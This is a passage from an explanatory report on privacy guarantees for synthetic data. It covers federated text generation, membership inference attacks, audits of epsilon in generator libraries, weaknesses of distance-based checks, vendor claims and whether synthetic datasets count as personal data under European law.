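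3. The phone adds a little random noise to its vote counts and sends them in a form that lets the server read only the total for all phones.
4. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from each total, because most candidates have few votes and their totals are mainly noise. It then samples from the remaining candidates in proportion to their votes.
5. It varies the chosen texts by masking some words and having a language model fill the gaps. The results are the next round's candidates.

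This took 11 rounds in the experiments. The server then used Llama 2 to write up to two million more texts in the style of the candidates selected by vote. This step uses no private data, so it adds no privacy loss.

Step 3 requires secure aggregation, a technique that hides each phone's counts from the server. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its counts and the other subtracts from its own. A single upload then looks random, but the numbers cancel in the total. With 1,250 phones, each adds only 1/1,250 of the noise variance that the guarantee requires, so its counts would be almost unprotected if the server could read them. The guarantee also fails if many phones leave out their share of the noise.

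A hospital that holds all its patients' records could use the same method without secure aggregation. It would limit the number of votes from each patient's records and add all the noise itself.

Hou and colleagues trained a small language model on the synthetic text and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in private texts it had not seen.

| Training data | Jobs | Forums | Microblogs | Code |
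|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 70.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 63.3% |
| PrE-Text, ε = 1.29 | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| PrE-Text, ε = 7.58 | 72.1% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Private data without protection | 73.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 68.0% |

At ε = 1.29, PrE-Text achieved between a third and three-fifths of the improvement that private data could bring. Raising ε to 7.58 improved accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This gain does not justify the weaker guarantee, which raises the maximum true positive rate of an attack from about 0.4% to nearly 100% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

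The noise harms the trained model much more when the server sees each person's contribution separately. Hou and colleagues also tested DP-Prompt, in which each phone paraphrases its own texts and sends the paraphrases to the server. Each paraphrase needs far more noise than a total across many phones would. On all four datasets, the resulting model was worse than one trained only on public data.

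The server can also use the synthetic text to train models that would not fit on a phone. Llama 2 7B predicted 45.8% of tokens in the jobs dataset before fine-tuning and 52.2% after fine-tuning on synthetic text at ε = 1.29. It reached 52.6% when fine-tuned on the unprotected private data.

### Summaries that the server can read before adding noise

In the 2026 method by Hoefler and colleagues, each client uses a public neural network to compress each of its images to 128 numbers. For each class, the client sends the server the number of images, the sum of their lists of numbers, and a table of sums of the numbers' products, which shows how the numbers vary together. The server sums the contributions from all clients and adds Gaussian noise. It then calculates an average and a spread for each class, draws new lists of numbers from the corresponding bell-shaped distribution, and decodes them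 into images.

The paper's introduction says that clients protect their summaries with differential privacy before sending them. But in the detailed protocol in its appendix, secure aggregation hides each client's contribution, and the server recovers the exact totals before adding noise. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on trusting the server to add the noise. The guarantee therefore protects people against anyone who later receives the synthetic images, but not against an honest-but-curious server, which can add the noise as agreed and still keep the exact totals.

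Suppose several hospitals pool photographs of blood cells, and only one photograph shows a certain rare cell. The total for that class is then that photograph's 128 numbers, which the public decoder can turn back into an approximate copy of it. The server also receives the exact count, which reveals that the class has one photograph. If only one hospital uses the system, secure aggregation hides nothing in any class.

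A single hospital could fix this by adding the same noise before it uploads the summaries, with no further loss of accuracy. Several hospitals could each add a share of the noise, as the phones do in PrE-Text. Hoefler and colleagues leave this to future work.

The main guarantee treats class labels as public, so it protects the content of a patient's scan but not the fact that it is labelled "malignant". The appendix describes how to protect class membership by adding noise to the counts as well, but the researchers have not measured how much this reduces accuracy.

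The next table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on synthetic images at ε = 10. EuroSAT contains satellite images, ImageNette contains images of everyday objects, and BloodMNIST contains images of blood cells.

| Method | EuroSAT | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries from 20 clients | 80.7% | 29.3% | 61.1% | 74.8% |
| Diffusion model with DP-SGD, all data in one place | 84.6% | 35.2% | 58.4% | 80.1% |
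| Diffusion model with DP-SGD at each of 20 clients | 31.6% | 9.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |

Summaries work far better than local training when each client has little data, because sums from many clients combine without loss. A hospital that already has all the records in one place and the necessary hardware would usually get more accurate results by fine-tuning a diffusion model.

### What attacks have found

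Hoefler and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on their system and report an AUC of 0.501, almost exactly chance. They argue that the attack fails because each image is one of hundreds in a total, and noise and random sampling further obscure its influence. This is plausible for typical images in large classes. But the AUC is an average, so it can be near chance even if a few images are exposed, and the result does not apply to a server that reads the exact totals.

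*Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025) tested a public release of data from about 600 University of Vermont students, who had worn rings that recorded their sleep and heart rate and had answered weekly surveys about stress. The researchers first matched four rows in the ring data to rows in the survey data by comparing the week, stress score and hours of sleep, which showed that removing names was not enough. They then made synthetic versions of the data with AIM, a generator that measures selected marginals with added noise and builds rows to fit them.

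Their membership inference attack measured the distance from a target record to the nearest synthetic one. At ε = 10 it did about as well as guessing. The test is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that ε = 5 is a fairly conservative choice. They attacked only eight records, at a single value of ε, because each attack required many runs of the generator. They chose records they could link across the two tables, and these did not necessarily have an unusually large influence on the generator. The formal guarantee at ε = 5 still allows a true positive rate of about 15% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the guarantee covers one row of the table, it does not cover all the weeks a student contributed.

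Distance attacks can also miss severe leaks. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, compared one with the row-counting attack that uses shadow datasets. Across 24 experiments, the counting attack found 16 cases in which a generator leaked more than its stated ε allowed, and the distance attack found seven of them. In the other nine, the distance attack's AUC was about 0.5 and the counting attack's was at least 0.95.

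The results for text are more encouraging. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, fine-tuned a small version of Gemma 3 with DP-SGD at ε = 10 and searched 100,000 synthetic texts for rare details from real records. They found some, but they also found details from records the model had never seen, so most matches were coincidences. Their tests found no significant evidence that the synthetic text depended on the training records. The same tests detected leaks when the researchers fine-tuned the model without noise, so the negative result is informative.

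The researchers also asked a hosted model, Gemini, to rewrite records without copying sentences or including personal details. In one collection, the rewritten texts contained 121 personal details that were each unique to one person. Of these, 116 came from the records Gemini had rewritten and five from an equally large group it had not. Asking a model to protect privacy therefore cannot replace a guarantee, and this method also sends the original records to the server.

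*SynBench* (2025), a benchmark of private text generators, reports measurable membership signals even at small values of ε. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, which permits some leakage. The differential privacy guarantee also covers only the private fine-tuning or voting, not what the underlying language model had already memorised from the web.

### Audits of the promised epsilon

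Software errors can invalidate a generator's differential privacy guarantee. To audit a generator, researchers run it thousands of times on two datasets that differ in one record and use an attack to infer which dataset produced each output. The attack's error rates give a lower bound on the true ε. If this bound is higher than the advertised value, the software has an error.

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro audited six implementations of three generators of synthetic tables, using 10,000 runs per audit. Four of the implementations broke their differential privacy guarantee by reading a column's range or list of possible values directly from the private data. If the oldest patient is 104, for example, the age column of the synthetic table may run up to 104, and the server then learns that someone of that age was in the data. Setting the ranges from public knowledge fixes this.

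They also found less obvious errors:

- One library reused the same random seed, so its "random" noise was identical in every run and protected nothing.
- An older version of another library added too little noise. With an advertised ε of 1, the audit measured at least 2.03, and with an advertised ε of 2 it measured 3.92.
- A generator entered in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST calculated its training length from the exact number of records. With one unusual setting and an advertised ε of 0.1, the audit measured 35.8. Experts had reviewed the code for the competition and missed the error.

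The researchers reported the errors in February 2024. By May, the developers of only two of the libraries had replied.

Audits of synthetic data alone can miss much of the leakage. For one implementation of the generator MST at ε = 4, an attack with access to the generator's parameters measured an ε of 3.10, while the best attack on the synthetic data measured zero. This may mean that keeping the generator in-house protects patients well, or that the attacks on synthetic data are weak.

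Newer work shows that actual leakage can be close to the limit guaranteed by differential privacy. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) compared ten identical records with the same ten plus one very different record. They measured leakage as μ, the distance between two bell curves representing the attacker's evidence with and without the added record. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the theoretical limit is μ = 0.45, and the audit found at least 0.43. Earlier audits at ε = 1 had found no leakage, partly because they used unstable thresholds for guessing that the record was present.

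This is good evidence that the audited library adds about the right amount of noise. It also means a hospital can't assume that real leakage is always far below the guarantee. However, the attacker in this audit could read both the synthetic rows and the noisy measurements inside the generator, and the main test used a simplified version of MST and AIM that measures one column at a time. A server that receives only synthetic rows about thousands of varied patients should learn much less.

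An audit also applies only to the software and settings it tested. It would not have caught the problem in Hoefler and colleagues' method, where the noise may be correct but the server has the exact totals before it adds the noise.

### The cost of the guarantee

On the Vermont students' data, accuracy fell as the privacy guarantee got stronger. A model trained on the real data to predict stress from survey answers explained 71% of the variation. When trained on synthetic data, it explained 68% at ε = 5, 61% at ε = 2 and 39% at ε = 1.

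Individual findings can be distorted more than overall accuracy. In the real data, students reported a stress score 0.90 points lower for each hour they slept beyond their own average. In the synthetic data, this difference shrank to 0.32 points at ε = 5 and reversed at ε = 1, so a researcher who used only the ε = 1 release could wrongly conclude that more sleep goes with slightly more stress.

Noise distorts the synthetic data most for rare groups, because the noise added to a group's total stays the same size however few people the group has. In the method of Hoefler and colleagues, the noise in a class average is therefore inversely proportional to the number of images in the class. With the paper's suggested clipping threshold and ε = 10, the noise in each of the 128 averaged values has a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a class of 1,000 images. For a class of ten, it is about 6,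 while the values typically vary by about 1 from image to image, so the synthetic images for that class would be mostly noise.

PrE-Text has a similar effect, but the cause is its threshold, which removes candidates with few votes. A kind of text that only a handful of people write may therefore disappear. People with rare conditions, who are the most exposed without differential privacy, are also the ones the synthetic data represents worst when it is used. No choice of noise can hide each patient in a group of three and still reveal much about the group, but a hospital can reduce the problem by merging small categories or pooling data with other hospitals.

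The systems differ widely in how much computation they need. KnowledgeSG requires the hospital to fine-tune a model with seven billion parameters, and RewardDS requires two training runs on much smaller models. In PrE-Text, a phone only compares texts, which takes less than half a second per text, compared with three seconds for training a small language model on the phone. The phone also downloads about a hundredth as much data per round as in ordinary federated training. Hoefler and colleagues' entire method takes 1.3 seconds for 1,000 images on a powerful graphics card, and each client uploads about 330 KB for ten classes.

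Auditing adds computing time. The 10,000 runs took between 35 minutes and 14 hours for small tables on a 32-core server. Almost no hospital could fine-tune a language model 10,000 times.

### Encrypted computation and secure hardware

A hospital could also try to keep its records hidden while the server works on them. With homomorphic encryption, the server calculates on encrypted records and returns an encrypted result that only the hospital can read. Secure multi-party computation splits the records among several servers, none of which can read them alone. Secure hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, decrypts the records only inside a protected part of the processor that the server's operator should not be able to inspect.

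Encrypted training and secure hardware can both use the real records, so they avoid the accuracy lost to synthetic data and noise. Encrypted training is usually far too slow for large models. Secure hardware is much faster, but the hospital has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these processors.

Encryption and secure hardware protect the inputs, whereas differential privacy limits what the output reveals. A model trained on encrypted records memorises them just as it would without encryption. If only the hospital decrypts and keeps the model, the server learns almost nothing. If the server also receives the finished model, or can query it freely, it can run the same membership inference attacks as on any other model.

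PrE-Text combines the two kinds of protection. Secure aggregation hides each phone's votes, and the noise limits what the total reveals. A hospital could likewise train a model with DP-SGD inside secure hardware. If the hardware worked as promised, the hospital would not need synthetic data to protect its patients from the server.

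## How synthetic data is checked in practice

Attacks that need hundreds of shadow generators take too much computing for most organisations to run before every release. Instead, these organisations usually compare the synthetic records with the source records and look for rows that are suspiciously alike. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) cites documents from Amazon, MOSTLY AI and Syntho that describe such checks, and more than a dozen research papers that use them.

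### Counting copies and measuring distances

The simplest check counts how many synthetic records exactly match a source record. A second check, distance to the closest record (DCR), measures how far each synthetic record is from its nearest source record. To judge whether the results are worrying, the organisation also runs both checks on real records withheld from the generator.

Suppose a hospital has four source records, each giving a patient's age and number of nights stayed: (34, 2), (51, 4), (67, 9) and (91, 30). The distance between two records is the difference in age plus the difference in nights.

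| Synthetic record | Nearest source record | Distance | Held-out record | Nearest source record | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (36, 2) | (34, 2) | 2 | (35, 2) | (34, 2) | 1 |
| (51, 7) | (51, 4) | 3 | (48, 4) | (51, 4) | 3 |
| (70, 10) | (67, 9) | 4 | (69, 12) | (67, 9) | 5 |
| (62, 30) | (67, 9) | 26 | (58, 6) | (51, 4) | 9 |

No synthetic record is an exact copy, so the dataset passes the first check. The distance check usually compares the 5th percentiles of the two lists. With so few records, the 5th percentile is the smallest distance in each list, which is 2 for the synthetic records and 1 for the held-out ones. The synthetic data is no closer to the source records than other real patients are, so it passes this check too.

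Yet the last synthetic record may reveal that a particular patient was in the source data. That patient stayed 30 nights, and no other patient in the source data stayed more than nine. If the generator seldom produces stays much longer than those in its source data, a server that knows about the 30-night stay can treat the synthetic record as strong evidence that the patient was included. The distance check rates this record as the safest of the four, because its nearest source record is 26 away and belongs to a different patient.

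A test based on the 5th percentile can also miss near-copies of real patients. With 1,000 synthetic records, the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th smallest distance. As many as 49 records could be near-copies and the dataset would still pass, provided the other synthetic records lay further from the source records than the held-out patients do. An inaccurate generator can easily produce records that far away.

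Some organisations add a third check, which divides a synthetic record's distance to the nearest source record by its distance to the second nearest. For the synthetic record (36, 2), the ratio is 2/17, or about 0.12. A low ratio means the synthetic record resembles one patient much more than any other.

Distances can also exaggerate the risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) notes that synthetic records will lie very close to real ones wherever the real ones cluster, even if no individual has much influence on the generator. A hospital with hundreds of 30-year-olds who stayed one night should expect exact matches. Comparing the distances with those for held-out records largely corrects for this. The paper also criticizes the score for averaging over people when each of them needs protection, and the comparison doesn't solve that problem.

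### Datasets that pass while attacks succeed

Yao and colleagues tested how often these checks miss a leak. They made more than 10,000 synthetic datasets by running three older generators on each of three datasets, two from censuses and one from a bank. For seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all three checks. The highest failure rate was 12%, for BayNet on British census data.

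They then attacked 100 outlying records in each combination, using the row-counting attack with 1,000 shadow generators. In most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of these records, and for some it exceeded 0.8. Leaving out the 12% of BayNet datasets that failed did not meaningfully change the attack's success.

To test whether only outliers were at risk, they attacked all 1,000 source records behind one set of BayNet datasets. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. Every dataset had passed, and would still have passed with the distance threshold set anywhere from the smallest value to the 10th percentile.

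The AUC for the most exposed person in the study was 0.94. This was the only person in the American census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". The generator CTGAN produced at least one row with that value in 92% of its datasets when the source records included this person's record, and in none when they didn't. As in the hospital example, the rows with that value were not the ones closest to the person's record.

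The checks also missed privacy leaks from two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance check. But on most of them, the attack that won the MIDST competition identified more than 5% of members using only the synthetic data, without misclassifying any of 200 non-members. Random guessing would identify about 0.5% under the same condition.

Some researchers use the average distance to rank generators by privacy, which assumes that leakage falls as distance rises. Yao and colleagues found correlations between distance and leakage ranging from −0.03 to 0.47. In the case with the highest correlation, leakage tended to rise with distance. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only ten datasets, but together they don't support the ranking.

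Publishing privacy scores can leak training records. Yao and colleagues cite work by Ganev and De Cristofaro in which an adversary who could repeatedly query both a generator and its privacy scores reconstructed entire training records. In the four-patient example, someone who submits (91, 29) and learns that the nearest source record is at distance 1 can try neighbouring records until (91, 30) returns 0, an exact match. A server that receives only a synthetic dataset and a single pass result learns far less, but any differential privacy guarantee for the generator covers neither that result nor a test score.

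### The case for cheap scores

In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) defend the simple measures, with qualifications. Several of them work at Aindo, which sells synthetic data. They tested the measures by deliberately adding risk. In one experiment they put source records into the synthetic dataset, and in another they overtrained the generator RealTabFormer until its error on unseen records was twice the minimum. The table shows scores on a scale where 1 is the worst, for census data (Adult), hospital data (Texas) and a larger census (Census). DOMIAS is the density attack described earlier.

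| Measure | All source records copied: Adult / Texas / Census | Overtrained generator: Adult / Texas / Census |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.02 / 0.94 |
| Distance to the closest record | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.57 |
| DOMIAS | 0.54 / 0.03 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.14 / 0.22 |

Both simple checks responded strongly to the added risk, since they had scored within 0.01 of zero without it. The distance check also detected the overtrained generator on the hospital data, where there were few exact copies. The score from the DOMIAS attack barely changed on the hospital data, even when the "synthetic" dataset contained every source record. An attack that is poorly suited to the data can therefore be worse at detecting risk than a simple distance check.

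These results are compatible with those of Yao and colleagues, who agree that distance checks detect large-scale copying. In this study, normally trained generators scored close to zero, the range in which Yao and colleagues found people exposed. A distance check takes almost no effort, and a hospital whose synthetic dataset fails one has good reason to withhold it, but passing rules out little beyond large-scale copying.

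Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also give a legal argument for simple measures. The test in European law is what an adversary could realistically do, and attacks that need heavy computing or access to the generator may go beyond that. The argument is weaker for a cloud server, which has no access to the generator but does have ample computing power.

### Attempts to improve the scores

One improvement separates what an attack learns about a person from what it could infer about anyone. Anonymeter, a tool by Giomi and colleagues that Plasencia Palacios and colleagues used, runs each attack on the source records and again on a control group that the generator never saw. It then calculates

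$$E=\frac{e_{\text{source}}-e_{\text{control}}}{1-e_{\text{control}}},$$

where *e* is the share of successful guesses. If an attacker infers the right diagnosis for 60% of the patients in the source records and 50% of those in the control group, *E* is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The 50% reflects general medical patterns, which the server could have applied to anybody.

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, use distances to estimate the probability that a patient's record was in the source data. The hospital measures the distance from each source record and each held-out record to its nearest synthetic record, then fits a smooth curve to each group's distances. For a patient at distance *d*, the probability of membership is the height of the source curve at *d* divided by the sum of both curves' heights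 at *d*. If the source curve's height is 3 and the held-out curve's is 1, the probability is 75%. The method trains no shadow generators and runs about 200,000 times faster than attacks that do. Because it gives a probability for each person, the hospital can measure the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which it cannot do with a single pass mark.

The accuracy of this method ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 97.5% across 24 combinations of generator and dataset. It was 84% accurate on CTGAN trained on about 460,000 Texas hospital records, which is surprising because the Vector Institute's more elaborate attack, on different data, barely beat guessing once the generator had 100,000 source records. Pathak and colleagues also report 71% accuracy on the same hospital data for DPGAN, a differentially private generator, which is close to the 73% that ε = 1 allows.

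As with the attack by Chen and colleagues on condensed images, a systematic difference between members and non-members could produce such results, for example if one half of the data came mostly from earlier years. A simple check would be to try to tell the two halves apart without any synthetic data. The method also uses only the nearest synthetic record, so it could miss a leak like the one involving the Dutch census respondent.

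A more direct check is to run the generator twice, on different records. *Privacy-hardened and hallucination-resistant synthetic data generation with logic-solvers* (2025) splits a collection of genomes into two similar halves and makes 120 synthetic genomes from each. It then compares how close the real genomes are to the synthetic ones from their own half and to those from the other half. Any consistent difference shows that the generator's output depends on the particular people it learned from.

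Two runs may still miss a leak that appears only sometimes. Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, say that an evaluation has to account for the randomness of generation. CTGAN omitted the Dutch value from 8% of the datasets it made with that person's record, so a hospital that checked only one dataset could have picked one without the value and wrongly concluded that the generator was safe.

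### What papers and vendors offer as evidence

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that researchers increasingly assume synthetic data is private without needing evidence. To measure this, they searched the text of about 18,200 papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at three large conferences: ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning) and ACL (language processing).

The search applied three sets of keywords to each paper:

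- Phrases such as "synthetic dataset" or "LLM-generated data" marked a paper as using synthetic data. Weaker terms such as "pseudo-labels" counted only near a word like "samples". Papers that only ran simulations did not count.
- Terms such as "privacy-preserving", "GDPR" or "personal data" marked it as invoking privacy.
- Terms such as "differential privacy" or "membership inference" marked it as offering evidence, either a formal guarantee or an attack.

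At all three conferences, a substantial fraction of the papers that used synthetic data invoked privacy without giving evidence. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers using synthetic data both mentioned privacy and included a privacy guarantee or an attack.

Zhao and colleagues say they designed the rules to undercount unsupported claims, but keyword matching can also overcount them. A paper that trains a model on machine-written maths problems and mentions personal data in its ethics statement would look like it makes an unsupported privacy claim. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that mandatory statements explain why nearly every NeurIPS paper contains privacy language. Unsupported claims could also be missed, because the terms that count as evidence include "epsilon", "delta" and "Laplace", which mathematical papers use for many other purposes. A keyword search also can't distinguish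 papers that attack their own synthetic data from papers that only mention someone else's attack. Reading a random sample of the papers by hand would show how large these errors are.

A smaller review of medical research had similar findings. Kaabachi and colleagues, as cited by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, examined 92 papers on synthetic data. Privacy was an intended use in 78 of them, but only 39 assessed it in any way, and 15 of those relied solely on differential privacy or on masking the data.

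Zhao and colleagues also compared seven commercial tools, using the vendors' public web pages, which may have changed since.

| Tool | Differential privacy | Checks on privacy or security |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic.ai | Available, off by default | None found |
| Hazy (SAS) | Mentioned | The vendor's own risk scores |
| YData | Adjustable ε | The vendor's own tests, including attacks |
| Gretel | Optional | The vendor's own privacy scores |
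| Syntho | None mentioned | Assessment by SAS, mainly of data quality |
| MOSTLY AI | Unclear | Security certificates SOC 2 and ISO 27001 |
| DataCebo (SDV) | Adjustable ε | Bundled tool that measures privacy loss |

The entry for MOSTLY AI is unclear because the paper lists differential privacy as optional in its main table but as absent in its appendix. The main table also lists Syntho as "audited", although the appendix reports that no privacy audit was found. The two security certificates cover how a company stores and handles its customers' data, not how much a synthetic dataset reveals to a server that receives it.

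Zhao and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims that synthetic data protects privacy. Anyone making such a claim should name the threat, state which risks the protection does not cover, and offer at least one piece of evidence, such as a stated ε or the result of an attack. A hospital could meet the standard by writing that it wants to stop a cloud operator from learning who was a patient, that the protection covers all of a patient's visits but not general facts about a disease, and that its generator has ε = 1.

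### Synthetic data as a way to reduce exposure

Many practitioners would say that synthetic data is meant to let developers write and test software without opening real records, not to guarantee privacy, and that full audits are often impractical. They would argue that a hospital still protects its patients better by uploading imperfect synthetic data than by uploading its records. An intruder who copies the server's disks would get a table in which most rows describe nobody, whereas the source records would expose every patient.

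Zhao and colleagues accept descriptions of synthetic data as only a way to reduce risk, and their standard sets no requirements for people who describe it that way. They object when others later treat that description as evidence of privacy. They respond similarly to the argument that finding no leak is good enough in practice. A failed attack is useful information, but organisations tend to treat it as conclusive. They also think a clear disclaimer would not be enough, because it does not tell readers which risks have fallen or by how much.

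The practical argument for synthetic data is strongest when the hospital would otherwise have sent the real records. It is much weaker when the hospital could have trained the model itself, because sharing even good synthetic data then adds a risk that would not otherwise exist. It is also much weaker if the hospital shares the data with ten companies instead of one because it believes the data is safe.

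This belief can lead people to drop all limits on sharing. Lincoln Stein, acting scientific director of OICR, a cancer research institute in Ontario, has said that the synthetic genomes from its OncoGAN system have "no connection to any real person" and "can be shared without limitation". But the output of a generator that learns from patients' genomes is connected to those patients, and only a guarantee or a test can show how weak the connection is.

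### The CanPath test of synthetic genomes

CanPath, Canada's largest population health study, and the University of Windsor have run such a test on synthetic genomes. Reem Al-Saidi led the work, which examined HAPNEST, a program that generates large synthetic datasets of genomes and traits. Wharrie, Yang and colleagues introduced the program in *HAPNEST* (2023).

Marra (2026) writes for CanPath, in *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?*, that the study shows why privacy has to be "proven, not assumed". In November 2026, CanPath published *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Schaessens Coleman, 2026), a page on the HAPNEST test. Both pieces suggest that the test found a problem. Al-Saidi does not appear to have published a paper with attack rates yet, so it is too early to say how serious the problem is or whether it affects other generators.

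The usual checks are especially weak for genomes. Each genome in the logic-solver study had about 65,000 measured positions. A synthetic genome could copy half of them from one patient and still not match anyone exactly, so a count of exact copies would be zero. A server that already had that patient's DNA could recognise them from far less than the copied half.

### Whether the server holds personal data

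In Europe, a hospital must also determine whether the synthetic dataset is personal data when the server holds it. If so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the server may do with the dataset and gives patients rights over it, whereas the server's use of a dataset that is anonymous there falls outside the regulation. As Plasencia Palacios and colleagues note, making the dataset involves processing personal data, so the hospital must comply with the GDPR for that step in either case.

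The GDPR covers information about anyone who is "identified or identifiable". Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the hospital or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. In 2014 a group of European data protection authorities named three risks to assess: singling out a person's record, linking two records about the same person, and inferring a person's attributes. Researchers often use membership inference, which is not on the list, as a test for singling out.

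On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-413/23 P on whether coded data is personal data for a recipient. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to names. The Court held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people. But the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, which it could.

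By the same reasoning, a synthetic dataset could be anonymous for the server but personal data for the hospital, which still has the source records. A cautious hospital would therefore tell patients about the server even if it considered the dataset anonymous there. However, the case concerned coded comments that each came from one person. A synthetic row usually corresponds to nobody, so the analogy does not settle what counts as identification in synthetic data.

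SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone* (2026), an interview with Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall of the assurance company DNV, also emphasises who holds the data. They say synthetic data can very often count as anonymous, and needs to be "anonymous enough" rather than perfectly so. They would judge this by what other information the holder can access, what it would gain from identifying people, and how much effort that would take.

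For a large cloud provider, some factors raise the risk of an attack and others lower it. The provider may host other data about the same patients, though its contracts should stop it from combining the datasets. It would probably gain little from identifying anyone, and doing so could damage its reputation. It has the computing power and expertise to run any attack described so far with little effort. A contract that forbids such attacks makes them less likely, but the hospital would be unlikely to detect one carried out on a copy of the synthetic dataset.

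European data protection authorities reject blanket claims of anonymity. According to Zhao and colleagues, they want a case-by-case assessment of memorisation, indirect identification and what someone could still infer, but they rarely require anyone to run an attack, specify an adversary or meet a numerical limit. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 concerns AI models, so it applies most directly to a generator that a hospital uploads and to the model the server trains.

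Utah took a more categorical approach in Senate Bill 149, a 2024 law that amended the state's consumer privacy act. According to Zhao and colleagues, the law treats synthetic data as non-personal when it lacks direct identifiers, with no assessment of what someone could infer from it. They add that such exemptions remove people's rights to see, correct or delete the data. On that reading, a shop could upload synthetic purchase records that reveal who its customers are, and the customers would have no claim under the act.

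*When are synthetic health data personal data*, a brief from GA4GH, an international alliance for sharing genomic data, predicts that general legal uncertainty will last for some time. A dataset's legal status can also change after upload, because the GDPR's test takes account of technological developments. Data that is anonymous today could become personal data if a better attack makes identification practical, and the server may still have a copy.
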